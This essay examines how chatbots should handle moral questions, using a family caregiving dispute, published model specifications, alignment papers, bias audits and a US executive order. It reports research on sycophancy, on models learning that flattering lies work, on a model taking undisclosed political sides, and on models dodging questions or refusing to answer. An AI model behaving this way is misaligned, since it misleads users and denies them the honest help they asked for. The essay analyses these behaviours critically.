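One test case is a man who asks a chatbot whether he was wrong not to take in his mother, who can no longer live alone. He has a spare room, and his sister, who lives in a one-room apartment, thinks their mother should move in with him. He refused and offered to pay for a care home instead. Nobody lied or broke a law, but his sister has stopped speaking to him.

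### Four ways to answer him

The model could withhold a verdict and help the brother think it through. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who is losing interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. The recommended reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and includes a question about when things started to change. The brother might similarly be asked what worried him when he pictured his mother in the spare room.

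*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gives a reason for this kind of restraint. People often hold values they can't measure on a single scale, so their preferences are incomplete. The brother may never have decided how much his mother's comfort matters compared with his marriage. A system that ranks the options for him could push him towards one before he has formed his own view.

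But he also asked whether he had wronged his mother, and that isn't up to him in the way a breakup is. Silence may also mislead him, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as approval.

The model could instead lay out the range of reasonable views, an approach called Overton pluralism. It might explain that some people think an adult child with a spare room owes a parent a home, others think paying for good care is enough, and others think it depends on what the parent wants. This tells him more than a question would, though he can still pick the view he arrived with.

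The model could also apply only a floor. If the brother had been spending his mother's pension or leaving her without food, the model would condemn that whatever any poll found. Refusing to live with her probably doesn't violate the floor, so a floor alone doesn't answer his question.

Finally, the model could follow the norms of the role it plays. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people have different goals and obligations as parents than as workers. They propose that an assistant should meet the standards of its task and role, and the ideal of a good assistant, rather than match a user's preferences. Those preferences may change, fail to settle some cases or be morally unacceptable. A good adviser would notice that the brother hasn't mentioned what his mother wants, and would ask. The adviser might also point out that his sister will do most of the visiting if the care home is near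 her.

Role norms offer less guidance on whether the adviser should then give a verdict. A mediator usually shouldn't, because both siblings have to trust the mediator, but a close friend probably should. People use the same chatbot as a mediator, a friend and a search engine, so the developer has to choose a role before its norms help much.

Still, people who disagree about the brother may agree about how an adviser should act. Those who would take their mother in and those who wouldn't can both accept that an adviser should ask about her wishes first. Agreement therefore seems more likely on norms for the adviser's role than on the verdict.

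### A floor with competence as the aim

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues for a floor in more detail. Kazeev and Phan think developers shouldn't align AI with aggregated human preferences at all, because even widely shared preferences can do harm. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. Where most people hold that view, a model that matched local opinion would endorse hitting children.

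They also argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty from an AI but reward answers that agree with them.

Kazeev and Phan therefore propose competence as the aim, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. They choose these because each can be checked against something other than people's approval.

| Part of the proposal | What to check it against | What it asks of a model advising the brother |
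|---|---|---|
| Competence | Outcomes, such as whether a damaged relationship recovers | Help him achieve what he wants, perhaps peace with his sister |
| Accuracy | Tests of calibration and forecasting | Correct him if he is wrong about his mother's condition or what care homes provide |
| Honesty | The model's own estimates of what is true | Don't promise that she will be happy there if that seems unlikely |
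| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone | Don't help him hide her savings so that the state pays for her care |

The proposal borrows its structure from constrained optimization. Let $C(a)$ be how well an answer $a$ solves the user's problem, and let $F$ be the set of answers that are accurate, honest and lawful. The model should choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in F} C(a)$$

The model should give the most useful answer that satisfies all three constraints. Refusing to answer usually satisfies them too, but it doesn't solve the user's problem, so Kazeev and Phan want the model to refuse only when no other response is permissible. The exception is when a law requires models to endorse a false claim, in which case they say the developer must obey or leave the market.

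Suppose the brother wants to stop feeling guilty and make up with his sister. A false assurance that his mother will love the care home scores 9 for usefulness, honest advice to visit some homes with his mother and sister scores 7, and a refusal scores 0. If the developer treats honesty as one more goal and subtracts 1 point for a lie, the false assurance still wins by 8 to 7. If the developer treats honesty as a constraint, the false assurance is ruled out whatever its score, and the honest advice wins.

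A system trained only on outcomes could learn that well-meant lies are effective. For example, Kazeev and Phan note that inflated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. They see lying for the user's own good as the mirror image of sycophancy, and their constraint forbids both. The model may still choose what to emphasize and when to raise it, as an honest doctor would.

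An assistant that scolds everyone who wants a sales pitch will lose its users, so those who think a model should follow no group accept a standard of integrity that is merely higher than the surrounding society's. The model may write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They say this compromises only the strictness of the standard, since outside benchmarks still determine what counts as more honest. But a developer can't set a standard above society's without looking at how honest that society is, so a population's habits still have some influence.

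### Where the floor leaves room for disagreement

Kazeev and Phan distinguish three kinds of adaptation to users:

- A model may adapt freely in matters such as language, formality and religious holidays.
- It should also adapt its advice when people make different but legitimate tradeoffs between values. A tradeoff is legitimate if no outside benchmark shows that one side is right and neither side requires breaking the floor.
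- It should not adapt to values that violate the floor, for example by treating bribery as acceptable where bribery is common.

They write that "most everyday human disagreement lives here," referring to legitimate tradeoffs. The brother's case is almost certainly one of them. No benchmark measures how much a son owes his mother, and a model could defend either sibling without lying or helping anyone break the law.

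So the floor doesn't determine whether he was wrong. Kazeev and Phan think that in such cases a model should usually present the range of reasonable views. They also say that advice is incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. If the family comes from such a culture, the model might therefore tell the brother that most people around him would expect him to take his mother in. That is sensible advice, but it brings back the question of whose expectations count, because the siblings may have grown up in one culture and live in another.

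A model that aims for competence still needs a measure of success, which could be whether the siblings make up, whether the mother is content or whether the brother's marriage survives. Kazeev and Phan would let the user's goal determine the measure, and they treat a dispute about the goal as another legitimate tradeoff. But people in a family quarrel often disagree about the goal itself, so a model that adopts the brother's goal favors him from the start.

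The floor still improves the conversation by stopping the model from flattering the brother or inventing facts about care homes. If the model corrected his mistakes, he might change his mind. The floor would help more in the many quarrels that depend on a lie or a factual error.

### Whether the floor is itself cultural

One objection is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are Western Enlightenment values presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defense of this floor comes from some tradition, but reply that its values differ in structure from others. They argue that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, while a view about gender roles can't be checked against anything outside people's opinions and can only be aggregated from them.

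This reply shows that developers can measure the floor without polling anyone, but it doesn't show that they should adopt it. An observer could also check whether a wife obeys her husband without asking what anyone prefers, and that wouldn't mean a model should promote obedience.

Kazeev and Phan give a better reply while discussing Yudkowsky's proposal to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. They argue that almost any set of goals needs accurate beliefs, competence, honesty and predictable rules to succeed. Whatever the brother and sister want for their mother, both need to know what is wrong with her. This argument strongly supports accuracy and competence, but it gives weaker support to an absolute rule against lying, because a comforting lie sometimes serves people's goals. Kazeev and Phan concede that people's extrapolated wishes might not include honesty or lawfulness.

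They also describe the floor as what people aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would want. A survey could test that claim. If the floor's authority comes from those aspirations, the floor is a version of the reflective standard, and the developer has to ask whose aspirations they are.

A more serious problem is that the floor contains no rule against cruelty. Kazeev and Phan present it as a way to keep a model from endorsing domestic violence, but they also report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. In those places, a parent can smack a child and ask the model whether it was wrong, and no one has lied or broken a law. Accuracy requires the model to mention the evidence that smacking harms children. But to conclude that the smack was wrong, the model also needs the premise that parents shouldn't harm their children for the sake of discipline. Kazeev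 and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain in place, so they seem to rely on such a premise without including it in the floor.

A developer could add a rule against cruelty. Most people would accept it, but the developer would have to defend it as a moral commitment, and people disagree about what counts as cruel.

### Whether the floor needs democratic approval

The other main objection is that a developer has no right to impose a floor that the public hasn't approved. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities can be wrong and have often supported discrimination. They also argue that a published floor is easier to challenge than ordinary training on human preferences, which reflects the views of whichever people the company paid to rate answers. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, and to let researchers, regulators and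 affected communities contest it.

The first answer doesn't address the whole objection, because someone can agree that majorities make mistakes and still deny that a company is entitled to correct them. The comparison with ordinary training is stronger, since nobody elected the raters either, but it shows only that a published floor is better than current practice. People could criticize a published floor, but they would have no power to change it. A developer could ask a representative sample of people to review the floor, and Kazeev and Phan don't explain why the company should keep the final say if that sample rejects part of it.

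How much this matters depends on what the floor requires. Few people would demand a vote before a chatbot could correct a mistake about dementia, and users can still ignore its advice. A rule that smacking is always wrong would override the considered views of many parents, so a developer would need to give them a fuller justification.

Kazeev and Phan also reject Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to let the people affected negotiate the standards. They reasonably worry that if the negotiators hold values that violate the floor, the standards they agree on may reflect those values. For example, if everyone in a family, including the daughter, believes that daughters must give up their jobs to look after their parents, they might all agree to that standard. Kazeev and Phan's floor wouldn't prevent this outcome either, since the family could be honest and law-abiding throughout.

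### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out when its models should take sides. The rules described here are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes list no change to the rules on objectivity, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

By default, the model's response depends on the kind of question:

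- On factual questions, it should emphasize the positions with the strongest evidence.
- On matters of taste, it should chat and respect the user's preferences.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.
- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, it should state clearly that they are wrong.

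When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support." Judging acceptance still requires choosing a population, because the view that the brother should take his mother in would deserve most of the space in some countries and much less in others. Evidence about how people fare in care homes can't show how much a son owes his mother.

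OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective, which the model should answer plainly. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the model should say yes. OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as a kind of agenda, because the refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative."

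OpenAI's rule covers discussing a topic, and a model can discuss the brother's quarrel at length without judging it. But part of the argument also applies to judgments. The brother has already refused, so if the model takes no side, his refusal stands and his mother goes into a home.

These are defaults. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can tell them to argue from a particular viewpoint, and OpenAI gives the example of an app that opposes affirmative action. OpenAI explains that only explicit instructions can override the objectivity default, so that a model's stance doesn't change in response to hints about the user. If OpenAI's models follow this rule, the brother shouldn't get a different verdict just because he sounds conservative. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that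 measure how closely they follow it.

OpenAI gives a related reason for having models follow a published order of instructions. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." That remark is about whose instructions a model obeys, not whether a chatbot may tell a man that he let his mother down. But OpenAI also says, more broadly, that models often face questions with no single moral answer that everyone can agree on, and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which tradeoffs a model should make.

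### Who decides what is reasonable

The main objection to following no group is that someone still has to decide which views count as reasonable and when the model should stay silent. OpenAI's examples show how much those decisions matter.

In one OpenAI example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI wants a balanced answer and rejects one that favors adoption on ethical grounds as too moralistic. In another, a user asks whether it's okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife, and OpenAI's preferred answer is that it's "perfectly okay" as long as both are comfortable with it. Many animal lovers think it's wrong to buy from a breeder while shelters are full, and many religious conservatives would disagree with the answer about erotica, but the model gives a verdict only on the erotica question.

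The difference may be justified, because the couple's reading affects only the two of them, and both consent, whereas buying a dog may affect animals in shelters. But that justification rests on the moral view that consenting adults may do as they like in private. There are good arguments for that view, but some populations reject it.

OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is inherently value-laden, and that its neutrality may be controversial because the model may stay neutral about things some people consider wrong. It also revised the wording of the section containing these rules after public consultation.

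### Reasons instead of averages

The best reply is that reasons can justify a standard even if it isn't the average view of any group. For example, someone has to write the rule that an adviser should ask what the mother wants, but the rule is justified because she will have to live with the result. That would be a good reason even if most people forgot to ask.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions a formal tool that could help, the abstract argumentation framework. It starts with a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is defensible if its members don't attack one another and if they answer every attack on the set by attacking the attacker. In the brother's case, the list might begin with two arguments:

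- A: He should have taken her in, because she needs company that a care home won't provide.
- B: He did nothing wrong, because a good care home will meet her needs.

A and B attack each other, so each is defensible on its own and the model should present both. Suppose the brother then mentions that the only home he can afford is badly short of staff. This new argument, C, attacks B, and nothing on the list attacks C, so B is no longer defensible, while A and C are defensible together. If he then finds a better home at the same price, that argument attacks C, and B becomes defensible again. The range of reasonable answers widens or narrows with the arguments, without anyone counting how many people hold each view.

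The method depends on what goes into the list. Someone has to decide that a son's wish for privacy isn't a decisive objection to A and that loneliness counts as an objection to care homes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that people will ultimately have to test formal theories of reasoning against human judgments. They also warn that several conflicting sets of arguments may survive, and that a system may need to keep all of them to avoid dogmatism.

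Another way to justify a standard is contractualism, which bases it on what the people affected could agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that the aim is mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare. It lists other possible aims, including the greatest total benefit and a solution that nobody could reasonably reject.

These can lead to different answers. The invented numbers below show how much each person would gain or lose compared with leaving the mother where she is.

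| Arrangement | Mother | Sister | Brother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She moves in with the brother | +6 | +4 | −3 | +7 |
| He pays for a home nearby and she spends weekends with him | +3 | +2 | +1 | +6 |

The first arrangement produces the greater total benefit, but if mutual benefit means that everyone has to gain, only the second qualifies. The third test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the arrangement, which depends on whether the brother's loss gives him a good enough reason to refuse when his mother would gain so much. None of the three tests requires surveying people about what sons owe their mothers.

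A chatbot can't do this calculation properly, because it has heard only from the brother. The paper proposes approximations for when a full contractualist analysis would take too much time or information. One might be the rule that siblings should share a parent's care according to their means. By that rule, the brother's offer to pay counts in his favor, though having a spare room weakens his case.

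Anthropic has also put more weight on reasons. In January 2026, the company announced in *Claude's new constitution* that it had replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Critics can dispute these explanations, but publishing them doesn't ensure that they are right.

The reply rebuts the claim that every standard is just some group's opinion, but it is a weaker guide to hard cases. Good reasons can rule out flattery, cruelty and advice that ignores the mother, but they may leave both siblings with a defensible position. The model could give the brother both positions, or tell him which it finds stronger and admit that a reasonable person could side with his sister. Choosing between those answers requires a view about what advice is for, and people disagree about that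 too.

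## Testing a standard for entrenched bias and partisanship

Almost any standard for a model's moral judgments can be criticized on the grounds that the model will entrench the biases of the people it follows or that it will favor one political side. Both objections are partly factual claims, so an auditor can test them.

### How a model could entrench a bias

Entrenchment happens in three steps. A model turns a lean in the population into a uniform verdict, many people hear that verdict, and their later judgments become the data for the next model.

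Suppose again that 53% of people condemn an act and 47% accept it. Everyone asks a model about it once a year, and one in ten of those who hear a verdict they disagree with adopts it. The outcome then depends on the model's policy:

| Policy | People who change their minds in the first year | Share who accept the act after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's verdict | 4.7% | 28% |
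| Draw answers in proportion to people's views | 5.0% | 47% |
| Give each user the verdict they already favor | 0% | 47% |

Under the first policy, a new survey after five years would find that 72% of people condemn the act. The developer might take this as confirmation, even though the model produced most of that majority. Proportional answers change just as many minds, but equal numbers in each direction. The third policy also preserves the split, but only because nobody hears the other view from the model.

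The evidence for the first step is good. Russo and colleagues found that models often settle on one verdict when people are evenly divided. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than models' responses did. But the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were more lenient than the "Am I the Asshole" forum, so a model may spread a lean that comes from its training rather than from the public.

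### Whether people adopt what they hear

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second step with two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall result.

Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both outlooks reject it. Comparing the two sets gives separate scores for each outlook. If $R_c$ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the outlooks conflict, and $R_a$ the share when they agree, the standard formulas are

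$$U = R_a - R_c \qquad\qquad D = \frac{R_c}{1-U}$$

$U$ measures how much good results influence a person's judgments, and $D$ measures how much rules against harm do. Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts where the outlooks agree and five of the ten where they conflict. Their $U$ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their $D$ is 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again. People who had talked to the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on $D$ and 0.98 lower on $U$ than those who had talked to the other model. Two weeks later, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the differences were still 0.53 on $D$ and 0.73 on $U$.

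Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the models' principles. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they had decided. New dilemmas at the last stage would have distinguished between these explanations.

The second experiment tested whether the effect extended to other topics. After discussing the dilemmas with a model or judging them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not mentioned. The rule-based model raised people's $D$ scores, and people with higher $D$ scores were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The results-based model raised $U$ scores, but that increase had no detectable effect on policy views.

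This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the researchers calculated the effect on policy views by combining the model's effect on $D$ with the link between $D$ and those views, and that link may have other causes. The effect also doesn't favor a party, because the 11 policies included abortion rights and gun restrictions as well as the death penalty and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The result fits Lyu and colleagues' earlier prediction that stricter rules against doing harm would make people wary of any new policy.

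Ordinary chatbots don't argue for one moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row, and most of these dilemmas are far from everyday life. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* covers subjects closer to ordinary use, although its participants saw human verdicts instead of a model's. Each of 2,159 people judged two of the forum's dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then learned what share of the forum agreed with them, without seeing any arguments, and everyone judged again.

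In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched verdicts or became less confident. Among people who saw how the forum had split, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The figure was 27.3% when people learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% when they learned that they were in the majority. Seeing the split also made some people more confident, more often when they were in the majority.

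Seeing a bare count of opinions moves people towards the majority, at least briefly. This is a problem for the suggestion that a model should report how people divide instead of giving a verdict. Reporting the split is more honest than hiding it, but it could still weaken minority views. The researchers suggest that systems which summarize opinion should also show how certain each side is. When participants saw both the count and the certainty, about a fifth of minority judgments weakened.

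### When norms change and the model doesn't

Nobody has observed the third step in everyday moral judgments, where people's altered views feed into the next model. The evidence comes from simulations.

In *ProgressGym*, an early attempt, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for people of that time. They set three tasks for AI alignment methods: track values as they change, predict how they will change next, and interact with the stand-ins without holding them back. For the third task, they trained each stand-in on the AI's output, so the AI and the stand-in influenced each other.

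Methods that extrapolated from past trends sometimes beat methods that only kept up with the latest values, but the simplest extrapolation never came first. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and admit that their stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. They also say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, yet their scoring rewards resemblance to later centuries, which treats later values as better. Later values do seem better on slavery, but that isn't a safe assumption for every change.

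Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a simpler mathematical model of people with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it gradually, so the picture is always somewhat out of date. The assistant pulls the user towards that picture, while experience pulls the user towards values that suit current conditions. If conditions change at a steady pace, the user ends up behind them by

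$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) \text{ steps}$$

where $w$ is how fast the user learns from experience, $\alpha$ how strongly the assistant influences the user, and $\lambda$ how fast the assistant updates its picture. With the paper's usual value of 0.05 for $w$, the lag is:

| Assistant's influence ($\alpha$) | Speed of updating ($\lambda$) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
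| 0 | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

People always lag a little, but an influential assistant with an outdated picture of its user makes the lag much longer. Updating that picture faster removes most of the extra delay. The user may not notice the problem, because an assistant that agrees with them seems trustworthy even when both are out of date, and sycophancy makes the problem harder to notice.

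The delay grows if people's values also shape the norms around them. Suppose norms respond to people's views as fast as people respond to norms. Without assistants, norms then change at half the pace they would if people's views had no effect on them. With assistants, that fraction falls to a third when $\alpha$ equals $\lambda$ and to a sixth when $\alpha$ is four times $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because people and institutions slow each other down.

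These figures show how entrenchment could work, but not how much of it to expect, because nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for a real chatbot. The model also rests on the assumption that current conditions are always a good guide. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this fails when a society starts to abandon human rights protections, and an assistant that held people to their old values would then do some good.

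The main results concern user matching, but an extension covers assistants that pull everyone towards values the developer chose. In that extension, communities become less distinct even if their members rarely influence one another.

### What revision requires

Entrenchment isn't inevitable, because developers can revise any standard. Companies replace their models far more often than countries rewrite their laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their published principles. But revision isn't automatic, because common training methods use preferences that people expressed at one time, and the finished model doesn't update them.

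A developer who wants to revise a standard needs fresh judgments that the model hasn't already shaped. One way to get them is to survey people before they consult the model. A better way is to run a trial:

1. Ask a sample of people for verdicts on a set of everyday cases.
2. Have half of them, chosen at random, discuss the cases with the model.
3. Several weeks later, ask everyone about new cases of the same kind.
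4. Compare how far each half has moved towards the model's verdicts, and whether its members now disagree with one another less.

If the two halves differ, the developer can estimate how much of a later change in public opinion is due to the model. The change isn't necessarily bad, since people may have heard a good argument for the first time. The developer should therefore also ask people for their reasons and check whether they can still state the opposing case.

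The developer should also keep the minority's arguments, because a later reviewer can't reconsider a view that the data no longer contains. Someone needs a date for the review and the power to act on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which an assistant reduces its influence and updates faster when its user becomes poorly matched to current conditions. They acknowledge that a real system would need a proxy for that mismatch. It would also need a way to tell whether a society is improving or getting worse, which no measure of change can provide. A moral floor could at least stop a model from endorsing cruelty when the public does.

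### Which moral concerns models take most seriously

The evidence for partisanship starts with moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. The theory divides moral concerns into a few "foundations". In their American research, liberals gave the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted the foundations more equally.

In November 2025, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* compared 21 models with a nationally representative American sample from 2015. Both groups had rated how wrong the conduct was in 116 short scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4.

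| Foundation | Example of a violation | Models' ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines in a play | More severe |
| Fairness | A student copies answers in an exam | More severe |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to change political parties | More severe |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | Less severe |
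| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders | Less severe |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it | Less severe |

The gap was widest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially leniently. More capable models had also drifted from the public in this direction. Grok, Llama and DeepSeek models were closer to the public.

This looks like a liberal lean, and several of the scenarios could easily appear on the forum, but there are other explanations. Companies train models to value honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty, and the study raises this possibility. Models that were harsher about care also tended to be harsher about authority and sanctity, which isn't the pattern among liberals. The public's views may have changed since 2015, and most of these models are now old.

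The ratings also don't show how often a model takes a side. A model that rates the employee's joke at 1.5 when people rate it at 2 is more lenient, but both ratings mean the joke is somewhat wrong. An auditor has to compare verdicts to find out which party a model agrees with.

### An audit of 100 dilemmas

Suppose an auditor gives 100 everyday dilemmas to a model and to members of two parties, A and B. The parties' majorities agree on 80 dilemmas and disagree on 20. These are the model's matches:

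| Dilemmas | Number | Matches with A's majority | Matches with B's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties agree | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| The parties disagree | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 91 | 81 |

The partisan gap, the difference between the model's rates of agreement with the two parties, is 10 percentage points. If the model had split the disputed cases evenly, it would have agreed with each party 86% of the time.

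The auditor should always report the gap together with the model's rate of siding with A on disputed cases, here 75%, because adding another 100 dilemmas on which the parties agree would halve the gap to 5 points without changing any verdict. Twenty disputed cases are also very few. In about 4% of audits, a model that chose a side at random in each case would side with one party or the other at least 15 times.

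A small gap doesn't make a model good either, since a model that answered all 100 dilemmas by coin toss would have no gap on average and would be useless. In this audit, the four verdicts that both parties reject may deserve attention before the other 20.

### Whether an even split is fair

Aiming for a model that sides with each party in ten disputed cases can conflict with the standard the developer chose. Suppose the parties are the same size, and that 55% of A's members condemn an act while 90% of B's members accept it. Overall, 67.5% of people accept the act, so a model that follows the national majority will side with B. If most of the disputed cases look like this, the model will side with B much more often than with A, even though the majority standard counts every person equally.

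The number of cases also doesn't measure their importance. A model could side with each party in ten cases but favor A on serious matters, such as smacking, affairs and care for aging parents, and B on minor ones, such as thank-you notes and tipping. Some disputes may depend on a factual mistake that is more common in one party, and the model shouldn't repeat the mistake to keep the count even. A quota would also reward extremism, because if a party's members adopted ten new positions that everyone else rejects, the model would have to side with them on five.

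People who lose on 15 of 20 disputed cases still have reason to ask whether the model applied the same principles to both sides. An auditor can check this by changing only the politics in a story. For example, a bride leaves her uncle off the guest list because he keeps starting arguments about politics. He supports party A in one version and party B in the other. If the model excuses the bride only when the uncle supports party B, it is treating the parties unequally, which is hard to defend.

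If a model passes the guest-list test but has a large partisan gap, its general principles probably appeal more to one party, and the developer has to defend them as in any other moral dispute. If a model fails the guest-list test, the developer should fix the model regardless of the size of the gap.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give a more general reason to distrust an even split. They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is a political position too. They add that saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. They also doubt that developers could build a perfectly neutral model, since the training data and the people who rate answers are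 biased.

This doesn't mean that an auditor can't measure a gap or a developer can't close one. It means that closing the gap wouldn't make the model neutral. Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to get closer to neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. Applied to the bride's question, these would work roughly as follows:

| Approach | What the bride gets | Main drawback |
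|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | She gets no help |
| Avoidance | General remarks about guest lists | They may confuse her or hint at a verdict |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A verdict labeled with its political leaning | The label may not stop it from influencing her |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whatever her politics | The model ignores personal details that may matter |
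| Reflective neutrality | An answer that reflects her own politics | It may reinforce her biases |
| System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | She has to know how they lean |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites, so a developer's promise of "neutrality" means little until they say which kind. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions instead of giving it one score. A partisan audit could supply some of the figures for the label.

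The researchers also tested which approaches models used, and found that a model can be neutral where it shouldn't be. They wanted direct answers on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 had the opposite problem, taking a side on about 21% of political questions without disclosing it. Newer models may behave differently, and the researchers chose the desired approaches themselves.

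### The US order on ideological bias

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and open about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favor of ideological dogmas.

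Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order tells the government to let companies comply by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions, specifications or test results, so it relies heavily on what Fisher calls system transparency. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

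The ban on building in ideology covers only what developers do intentionally. If training a model for honesty also made it lenient about disloyalty, its developer might not have broken the rule, even if the partisan gap were large. The order also illustrates Fisher's argument. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many Americans regard these concepts as descriptions of fact and many others as ideology, so classing them as dogma favors one side. A government of the other party could keep the same principle and name different dogmas.

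In December 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include terms on the two principles in every new request to buy a language model. According to Government Executive (2025), agencies also had to review existing contracts and had until March 11, 2026, to update their internal rules. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies seeking contracts must measure their models' political bias and disclose it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

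The order doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells the public about weddings or loans, but bias tests made for federal buyers could still affect it, because companies often sell versions of the same model to agencies and the public. The choice of test questions matters because a model might look even-handed on taxation and still favor one party's view of family duty.

OMB's memo has an end date, which most standards for models lack. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the memo as expiring on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director intervenes. A developer could also set an end date for a moral default, so that keeping it would require a new decision.

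### Uneven treatment of religion

A model may also treat groups other than parties unequally. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) used a reversal test on religion. They told 20 models that a lifelong member of one group felt drawn to another, asked for each model's thoughts, and then swapped the two groups. They used 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which made 182 requests per model. Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

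If $J_r$ is a model's average rating for joining group $r$ and $L_r$ its average for leaving, then its asymmetry across all $R$ groups is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |J_r - L_r|$$

A model scores 0 if it encourages joining and leaving every group equally, or discourages both equally. Every model showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. On average, the models encouraged joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith more than leaving them. The reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses.

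Israelsen and colleagues deliberately don't call this bias. Some religions don't seek or accept converts, and some make leaving costly, so good advice may depend on the direction of conversion. The guest-list test is cleaner because the uncle's political party is irrelevant to whether his behavior justifies leaving him out.

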